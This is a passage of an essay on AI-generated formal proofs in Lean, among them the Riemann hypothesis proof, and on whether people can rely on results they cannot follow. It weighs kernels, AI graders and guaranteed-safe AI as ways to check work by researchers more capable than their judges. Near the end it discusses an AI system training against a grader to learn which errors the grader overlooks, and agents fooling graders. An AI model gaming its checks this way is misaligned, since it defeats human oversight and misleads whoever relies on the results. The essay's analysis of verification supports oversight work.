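where n runs up to y and Λ(n) is the weight in the definition of ψ. The terms after the sum cancel its main growth. What remains is the constant log 2π, a negligible contribution from the trivial zeros, and −y^ρ/(ρ(ρ − 1)) for each other zero ρ. If the hypothesis is true, each of these terms has size √y/|ρ|². The sum of 1/|ρ|² over all the zeros is 2 + γ − log 4π, or about 0.046, so G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π.

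A zero with real part 0.6 would instead contribute a term that swings between positive and negative values and grows like y^0.6. At y = 10^100, y^0.6 is ten billion times √y. For any small ε, the hard estimate keeps certain combinations of these sums below y^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout some stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. A zero too far to the right would push the combined sum above that bound somewhere in such a stretch, so no such zero exists. The terms for different zeros could partly cancel, so the proof uses high derivatives to isolate one of them. The functional equation, a symmetry of these functions, then excludes zeros too far to the left.

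People could follow those last two steps, and a kernel checked them separately with the estimate as an assumption. The estimate was much harder to follow. It uses chains of about √x theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function on one group into another on a different group. Some readers needed software just to find out which areas of mathematics the modules belonged to. The classifier behind a map called *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* matched a language model's reading of a module only about half the time.

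Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, reached 265 pages by November 22. It covers only the zeta function and derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further assumptions without proving any of them outright. Rubinstein describes it as a working draft. The guide helps people study the proof, but it isn't enough on its own to justify accepting the theorem.

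*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version of the proof came to 60,000 pages and that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Even 60,000 pages is four times the length of the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

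### Shorter proofs within days

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. It rewrites Alpöge's argument in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant to be more readable. The number of modules fell from 175,187 to 794. Rubinstein ran Comparator on the compact edition with six kernels, and all six had accepted it after five hours.

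The shorter version uses a newer Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions were the same in both but some lower-level ones had changed, and nobody had formally proved the two versions equivalent. The models behind Artificial Wasteland compiled their 32 theorems about the statements with each version without changing the theorems, so an important difference is unlikely.

The rewrite added little to people's confidence in the theorem, which was already high, but it made the proof much easier to study. At 76,000 lines, the compact edition is about half as long as the Rocq formalization of the Feit–Thompson theorem. A group of specialists could realistically read it, though code this compact is probably dense. Its length also supports Alpöge's guess that most of the original was unnecessary. By December 1, when the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge, there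 was enough to explain to an audience of hundreds. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematicians crowding into the main lecture theatre.

An AI result from October became easier to understand even faster. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that a list of short conditions all hold. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ > 0. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

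The difference probably comes from the kind of mathematics involved. Refuting the hypothesis takes only one algorithm and a proof that it is correct and fast, and specialists can take an algorithm apart and rebuild it. But Alpöge's estimate combines several large areas of number theory, and few people know more than one or two of them well.

Other researchers did not have to wait for the simpler proofs. Many papers show that some problem is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Their conclusions about hardness lost that support once the hypothesis was known to be false, whether or not their authors understood the new algorithm.

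### May people rely on a proof that nobody has followed?

Mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Anyone who used the classification of finite simple groups before October 2026 relied on a proof that probably no one person had checked in full, and part of it was wrong. They trusted it because they trusted the authors and referees, and because decades of use had produced no contradiction. Someone who uses the Riemann hypothesis now relies on experts who have examined its one-line statement and on several independent programs that have checked the proof.

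Anyone with a large enough computer can also repeat the check. McBurnett, who does not claim to understand the mathematics, did this for all the Lean proofs that OpenAI released in October. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, sees this as an advantage of mathematics over other sciences. To check a proof, Collas writes, one needs "No API key, no compute parity, no permission." To test most of an AI company's claims, a researcher has to ask for access to its models, and the company can withdraw that access.

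Another claimed proof of the same generalized hypothesis appeared on November 20, when Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a specialist, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had contacted Vakil about problems that AI models had found in the argument. People could read Masullo's proof but had no good reason yet to believe it, whereas they had good reason to believe Alpöge's without being able to read it.

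The best-known argument against relying on formal proofs is much older. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of explaining the proof to each other, looking for simpler versions, and using the result in other work, which exposes most errors. A formal proof that a program is correct is too long and dull to go through this process. In one of their examples, a programmer submits 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought this message should not convince anyone.

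De Millo and colleagues were right that a single unexamined program deserves little trust. But the message about the Riemann hypothesis came from programs that many people had examined and attacked, particularly during that summer's search for kernel bugs. People had discussed the statement too, and their discussion of the condition s ≠ 1 is a good example of the social process that De Millo and colleagues described. For a Lean proof, people can concentrate on the statement and on the checkers, which are short enough to study and which many proofs share. This works less well for an obscure theorem with a long statement that nobody has a reason to read. The argument of De Millo and colleagues is still strong for most of OpenAI's 722 papers.

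Thomas Tymoczko raised a different objection in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. Tymoczko imagined a society of Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He argued that "the computer says" is logically no better. Accepting the four-color theorem means accepting evidence about how well a machine works, so mathematical knowledge comes to depend partly on experiment.

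This is a fair description of what happened in November. The belief that con-leche ran correctly on Sutherland's machine is a belief about a physical object, but so is the belief that a referee stayed alert through page 900, and the evidence for that is usually weaker. The Martians could not look inside Simon or compare Simon with a second genius built on different principles, whereas people did the equivalent of both with Lean's kernels. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem in Rocq in 2005. A reader still has to trust a machine, but no longer has to trust the programs that Appel and Haken wrote for this one problem.

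In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman complains that a Lean certificate gives mathematicians nothing to argue with. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between someone making a claim and a skeptic who resists it. The skeptic learns by resisting. For example, someone who doubts that a line meets a circle in at most two points may try to picture three, fail, and see why the claim is true. Lean checks every step in the skeptic's place, but the person who receives the certificate has not gone through that exercise and so believes the theorem on authority.

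Friedman is right about people who only read the announcement, but the same is true of a mathematician who cites a paper without reading it. Friedman's standard, that one knows only what one has personally studied, would rule out much of what mathematicians use every day. A Lean certificate is also a different kind of authority from a famous mathematician's word, because people who doubt the mathematician may need years of study to test the claim, but they can check the certificate in an afternoon on a rented computer. This makes it reasonable to believe the theorem, though it doesn't provide the insight that Friedman values.

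### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for work in geometry, thought this insight was the purpose of mathematics. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he suggested that the controversy over the four-color theorem had little to do with doubt about the theorem's truth. People wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result. Collas quotes his conclusion from the essay: "What we are producing is human understanding."

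In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) apply this to AI. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because no one could write a very long logical proof without first having the ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede accept that this gives certainty, but they call the result an answer, not a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute also says that a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem is valuable because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding."

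Hales instead values mathematics because it is consistent and because science and civilization can rely on it. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge the opposite danger. Thurston's theorem on three-dimensional spaces came with incomplete proofs, and critics complained in 1993 that a major insight without a full proof could block other people's work.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because different uses of a theorem require different things. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers needs only the truth of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. To test a number n, it tries a series of other numbers, called bases, any of which may reveal that n is composite. Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every composite n has a base below 2(log n)² that reveals it. For a number near 10^100, that means trying at most about 106,000 bases. This guarantee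 depended on an unproved hypothesis until November 2026, and people can now rely on it without knowing how Alpöge's proof works.

Emil Artin's conjecture on primitive roots includes the claim that, for infinitely many primes, the powers of 2 leave every remainder except 0 when divided by the prime. For example, they leave the remainders 2, 4, 3 and 1 when divided by 5. Christopher Hooley proved the conjecture in 1967, but he assumed a Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions than Alpöge's theorem covers. Alpöge expects the method to extend further. Judging whether it will reach the functions Hooley needed requires understanding why the proof works, which the certificate doesn't explain.

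So it is reasonable to rely on the theorem as stated, and Thurston's argument is a reason to keep working on the proof. It would count against relying on the theorem only if people stopped trying to understand results once Lean had checked them. Collas has a similar worry. Machines can now take over responsibility for correctness, which Collas calls the cheap half of the work, but reading a proof, repairing it, teaching it and connecting it to other mathematics takes years, and nobody pays for it directly. In a summer 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for explaining it and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

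The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI that mathematicians drew up in under a year, asks them to do part of this work. According to Collas, its seventh recommendation is to explain AI-assisted results to the public and put them in context. In the first days after November 20, nobody could have done this properly for the Riemann hypothesis. A certificate doesn't explain a proof, but it makes explaining one less risky, because someone who spends a year on an unchecked proof may discover that it is wrong. If one of Rubinstein's thirteen assumptions turns out to be false as written, the guide will need correcting, but the theorem will still be true.

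## What checked proofs can do for verifying research beyond human ability

Mathematicians accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any of them could follow it. If AI systems become better than people at research in general, they will produce many results that nobody can yet follow, and somebody will have to decide which ones to rely on. Formal proofs suggest that a weaker judge can accept a stronger researcher's result if the proof passes a sound checker and the judge can read the statement being proved.

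A result from September 2026 shows how well this can work. According to Lean FRO, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped to prove a new bound of 186 on gaps between primes, with a Lean formalization. The theorem is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. Two lines are enough to state it:

```lean
def PrimeGapsAtMost186 : Prop :=
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ p < q ∧ q ≤ p + 186 ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime
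```

In words, beyond any number N there are two different primes at most 186 apart. The condition `p < q` makes them different. Without it, q could equal p, and the theorem would follow from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. To notice this, a reader needs to know what a prime is, but not how to prove bounds on gaps between primes.

The method works when four conditions hold:

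1. Somebody can state the claim in a formal language.
2. The statement is short, or it uses definitions that experts have already examined.
3. A proof exists, and people or AI systems can find it.
4. Checking the proof is cheap enough for others to repeat.

The computation needed to check a proof is rarely the obstacle, since independent kernels took only minutes to check the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis. But the other conditions can fail even in mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups needs 5,600 lines of definitions that perhaps nobody has read carefully. A claim can also be convincing without having a proof. People have tested Goldbach's conjecture on every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but such testing can't produce a proof for all even numbers that a kernel could check.

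### Algorithms, software and cryptography

Theorems about algorithms are almost as easy to check as other mathematics, but their statements depend on a definition of a computer. For example, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis puts an upper bound on the number of steps a method takes to solve 3-SAT. If the Lean definition let a program multiply numbers of any length in one step, the program could pack a huge number of cases into one number and process them together. The theorem might then be true only because of this unrealistic definition. Complexity theorists have standard definitions that avoid this problem, so a reader can compare the Lean version with those.

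Software should suit formal checking too, because a program is already a precise text. Lean FRO's timeline includes Amazon's verification of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, and Microsoft's verification of code in its cryptographic library SymCrypt. Amazon's engineers wrote Cedar's specification, which consists of a model of the language in Lean and the properties they wanted to prove, such as that a rule forbidding an action always overrides the rules that permit it. The proofs cover the Lean model, but customers use a version written in Rust, so the engineers also run both versions on large numbers of generated inputs and compare the answers.

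A specification is easier to judge when experts agreed on its main definition long before, as with SampCert, a differential privacy library that Amazon uses in a service for analyzing shared data. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. For ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so a result with a 20% probability without your record has at most a 22.1% probability with it. The claim covers every possible set of records, and no test could check them all.

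Most programs have no such definition. For a compression library such as lean-zip, a natural property to prove is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. These functions have that property:

```lean
def compress (data : List UInt8) : List UInt8 := data
def decompress (data : List UInt8) : List UInt8 := data

theorem round_trip (data : List UInt8) :
    decompress (compress data) = data := rfl
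```

A round-trip theorem guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. It doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it. Lean-zip is a real compression library, but a reader couldn't tell this from a round-trip theorem alone. Leonardo de Moura discussed "requirement gaps" and "model gaps" in an October interview, Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026). The missing size condition is an example of a requirement gap. Cedar's engineers need their tests because of model gaps, where a model differs from the program it describes.

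In cryptography, a successful attack is much easier to check than a claim of security. If an AI system reports that it has factored 8,051, anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. But nobody has proved that factoring large numbers has to be slow. Such a proof would also show that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly, which would settle the open question of P versus NP. Most security proofs therefore assume that some problem is hard, and a proof checker can't test that assumption.

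Bob DyLean, another project on Lean FRO's list, analyzes cryptographic protocols symbolically. Researchers using this method assume that encryption is perfect. In this model, an attacker can intercept, copy and forge messages but can read an encrypted one only with the key. A proof can rule out every attack that combines these moves, but it doesn't rule out breaking the cipher itself or inferring the key from how long a computer takes to decrypt a message.

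### Physics, AI research and experiments

In theoretical physics, AI agents can already correct their judges without a formal proof. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 unpublished problems from current research. Most extend a known result with known techniques, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

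Physicists usually give an answer as a formula, which they can write in many equivalent ways. The organizers therefore added specific values to such problems and asked for a number, so that a program could compare the agent's answer with the expert's. One problem was to calculate how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The organizers set the refractive index to 1.5 and gave the particles' mass and speed, among other values.

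At first, Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. The organizers consulted the experts who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers were right in every case. The judges were weaker than the researcher they were judging, at least on those problems, but still reached the right verdict because each disagreement pointed to a calculation that an expert could repeat in about a day. If Astra had made the same mistakes as the experts, nobody would have rechecked the solutions. For a calculation that takes people years, or that no person can do, there would be no reference answer to compare against.

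Comparing numbers also has limits that a proof doesn't. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that numerical agreement doesn't establish that an argument is valid. For example, the formulas x² and 2x agree at x = 2. The unusual values that Chandra and colleagues chose make such coincidences very unlikely, but a derivation with an unjustified step can still produce a correct number. They also found, after the final runs, that two of their questions left a convention open, so more than one answer was reasonable. Stating those questions in Lean would have required choosing a convention.

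A formal proof could show that a number follows from certain equations, but not that they are the right equations. For example, two weaker agents used formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime in a problem about a four-dimensional one. If someone had entered those formulas as assumptions, a kernel would have accepted a correct calculation from them. Some parts of physics, such as much of quantum field theory, also use methods that physicists trust but can't easily state as precisely as Lean requires.

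Some claims about AI systems can be proved. TorchLean, released in May 2026, connects Lean to PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build neural networks. For example, a tiny network might compute max(0, 2x − y) from two inputs, x and y. If each input changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most 3ε. So if the output is 0.3 above the threshold for some decision, changing each input by less than 0.1 cannot reverse the decision. This is true for infinitely many inputs, so proving it is much better than testing it.

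Most decisions in AI research concern something other than proofs, such as which experiment to run or whether a training method will still help with a larger model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated models for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the tasks that required judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

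Models are improving at such tasks. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". But these ratings rest on the opinion of METR's own staff. Once a model designs better evaluations than they can, they may no longer recognize a good one, and a proof assistant's kernel can't replace their judgment because there is no formal statement to check.

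AI abilities may also grow fastest where people need the least help judging the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models by rewarding correct answers. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* found little evidence that any simple property of tasks predicts how well agents do, though its author mostly attributes this to the limits of the data. Models also have some ability at work that is hard to grade and that people have to grade themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research.

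Experimental science fails the third condition most clearly, because its main claims have no proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous. The answer also depends on facts about human cells that people can learn only by observation. A proof can show that a statistical test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time if its assumptions are true, but somebody still has to check that the laboratory didn't mix up the samples.

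### The proposal to secure AI by proof

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss poisonous molecules because they want to extend proof well beyond mathematics. They argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety, as aircraft makers do. They don't think testing is enough. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

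The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. People can check the guarantee without understanding how the AI system works inside, just as they can check a Lean proof without trusting its author.

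A very small example is a self-driving car that has to stop within 7 meters:

```lean
theorem stops_in_time (v a d : ℝ) (h0 : 0 ≤ v) (hv : v ≤ 10)
    (ha : 8 ≤ a) (hd : 7 ≤ d) : v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ d := by
  rw [div_le_iff₀ (by linarith)]
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg (sub_nonneg.2 hd) (sub_nonneg.2 ha),
    mul_nonneg h0 (sub_nonneg.2 hv)]
```

The car's speed is v, in meters per second, and d is the distance to an obstacle in meters. The world model includes the hypothesis `ha`, that the brakes slow the car by at least 8 meters per second every second, and the formula v²/(2a) for the stopping distance. The specification is that this distance is at most d. At the highest speed and with the weakest braking allowed, the car needs 100/16 = 6.25 meters to stop. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 2 meters per second every second, and it would need 25 meters. The theorem would still be true, but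 the car would hit the obstacle.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, and they rank models by how much safety they would give. The lowest rank is having no model, followed by a trained simulator that nobody can read, causal models that experts have fully audited, and models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics. The highest rank needs no model because the system meets the specification in every possible world. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people might want. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI would have to help build the model for a system that deals with the world economy.

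One objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model. Part of their answer is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but with ε = 0.001, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. To keep it at 99% for a million steps, ε has to be about one in a hundred million. The proof can't establish that ε is this small. People have to estimate it from observations, which brings back some of the uncertainty the proof was supposed to remove.

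They also argue that an AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. In practice this may not help much, because an AI system needs to find only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. The system's own model of the world might also be one that nobody can read. Their much stronger reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, someone who reads the assumption `8 ≤ a` can ask whether it holds on ice.

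People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest proving that the system is safe for a whole range of possible behavior. A wider range makes the system safer but limits what it can do. For example, if the model allows a pedestrian to jump in front of a self-driving car at any moment, the verifier might approve the car only if it stays parked.

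Later work has not removed these difficulties. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its priorities but describes verifiable world models as challenging to construct. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions don't make a model safe to use. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory, its choice of plan or the way it carries out an action. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful, because researchers can already train some world models and measure the error from simplifying. Such measurements could support an estimate of ε, as long as the system stays in conditions similar to those of the measurements.

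Critics have also proved that no method of this kind can be complete. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its result in its title, and a standard argument shows why something like it must be true. For any harmless program P, we can write a second program that runs P and then does something harmful if P finishes. The second program is safe exactly when P runs forever. If a finite set of rules could certify every safe program and no unsafe one, we could always learn whether P stops by running it while searching for a certificate for the second program. Either P would finish or we would find a certificate. But no general method can determine whether any given program stops. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit from the amount of information in a formal system, and this limit holds regardless of the verifier's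 computing power.

These theorems matter less than they seem to, for the same reason that uncomputability doesn't rule out useful translations into Lean. A developer can reject any system that lacks a certificate, though this means discarding some safe ones. For systems that act in the open world, the more serious problem is that a valid certificate may rest on a bad model or specification.

The proposal is therefore most promising for narrow systems with well-understood surroundings. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, nobody has specified harm in a form that a verifier could use, and a proof about a simpler property could make people too confident in its safety.

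### AI graders of written proofs

Language models can also grade written proofs without translating them into Lean. This would be useful because, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes, checking AI-written proofs is one of the main bottlenecks in using these models for research. Human referees are scarce. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), thirty experts were needed to review one round of First Proof, a test in which AI systems attempt unpublished research problems. They had at most fifty proofs to read, since five systems had tried ten problems each. Incorrect solutions could receive negative scores, partly because they waste readers' time.

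Proofs are hard to grade because one wrong statement can be followed by pages of correct reasoning. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that such an error can be completely invisible on the surface. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested 20 models on 48 competition solutions in which people had planted subtle errors. On a scale of 0 to 7 points, two human experts gave the same grade only 58% of the time but were within one point 85% of the time. No model agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

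Stricter checking catches more invalid proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested AI graders on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. Ordinary graders repeatedly accepted some of the invalid proofs. An agent that checked every step separately found the fatal error in all 10, but it accepted only 8 of the 11 valid proofs. It rejected one valid proof for dividing by numbers that the stated definition allows to be zero. The human expert had relied on an unwritten convention that these numbers are positive. The agent's objection was pedantic but reasonable, since a Lean user would have had to add that condition to the statement.

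Ten proofs are too few to show that the method never misses an error. A grader that misses one flawed proof in ten would still catch all ten about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Larger tests have problems with their answer keys. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a test that includes papers whose authors later corrected an error. An objection to a different step counts as a false alarm, even though it may identify a second, unknown error, so the reported false-alarm rate is an upper limit. Another language model decides whether the grader's objection is in the right place, and it accepts an objection to any part of a theorem that contains the known error.

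Results are better when people already know the answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a test in which models are asked to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the AI judge only has to decide whether the model claimed one. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses.

Formal checking and AI grading fail in different ways. A kernel very rarely accepts an invalid proof, but it checks only the Lean version. An AI grader reads the argument that people will actually learn from. It can point out a gap without filling it, and it costs far less than a formalization, but its approval is weak evidence. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one AI model to attack another's claims in economic theory, notes that a verifier's failure to break a claim shows only that the attacks it tried did not work, and that both models may accept the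 same false lemma.

The difference grows when the author of a proof can try again. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 10% of flawed proofs, and an AI system submits ten different flawed proofs of the same false theorem. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An AI system that trains against the grader could succeed much more often by learning which errors the grader overlooks. Ten attempts against a kernel are no more likely to succeed than one, unless the system finds a soundness bug. A kernel is therefore a much safer check on a researcher more capable than the people in charge, and an AI grader is more useful for finding errors than for certifying that there are none.

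### Translating proofs and discovering them

Success at formalization shows less about research ability than the length of the proofs suggests. When Anthropic released its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it wrote that "what's novel here is the verification"; Wiles had already found the argument. The agents chose definitions and kept a long project consistent, which researchers also need to do, but researchers must also find an idea that works when nobody knows whether one exists.

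LeanMarathon's agents discovered some mathematics while filling gaps in the paper about irrational sums, as did Axiom's in the classification of finite simple groups. In both cases, however, there were strong reasons to expect that a repair was possible, and specialists helped Axiom find one. Theo found no repair for the proof about fractional covers, a single case that shows how formalizing can turn into a research problem that an agent fails to solve.

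First Proof is more direct evidence because its problems have complete but unpublished solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports on 39 solutions by four systems. On three of the ten problems, AI systems produced different arguments from the human ones. One of these arguments, about equations with random noise, impressed the referees. The systems tended to do best on problems that resembled results in the literature. In the third round, in October, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Another system, which used Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to submit answers to five. Solutions with small, easily fixed errors could count as correct.

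These systems can clearly discover proofs, and the wave of AI results in the second half of 2026 is further evidence. But mathematicians chose the First Proof problems and knew that each had a solution of at most twelve pages, and choosing a problem takes a different skill from solving one. Chandra and colleagues say that agents asked to suggest new physics problems focus on details that people would find uninteresting, and that agents are poor at switching to a simpler question when the original is too hard. They offer this as an impression they can't quantify.

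Formalization can still help with discovery. Anthropic reports that Claude has formalized many of its recent results while working out the proofs, and that it seems to use the partial proofs to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation. A wrong lemma can then fail within minutes, before the agent builds on it. In most of physics and AI research, an agent must get such feedback from a simulation, an experiment or a grader that it might be able to fool.
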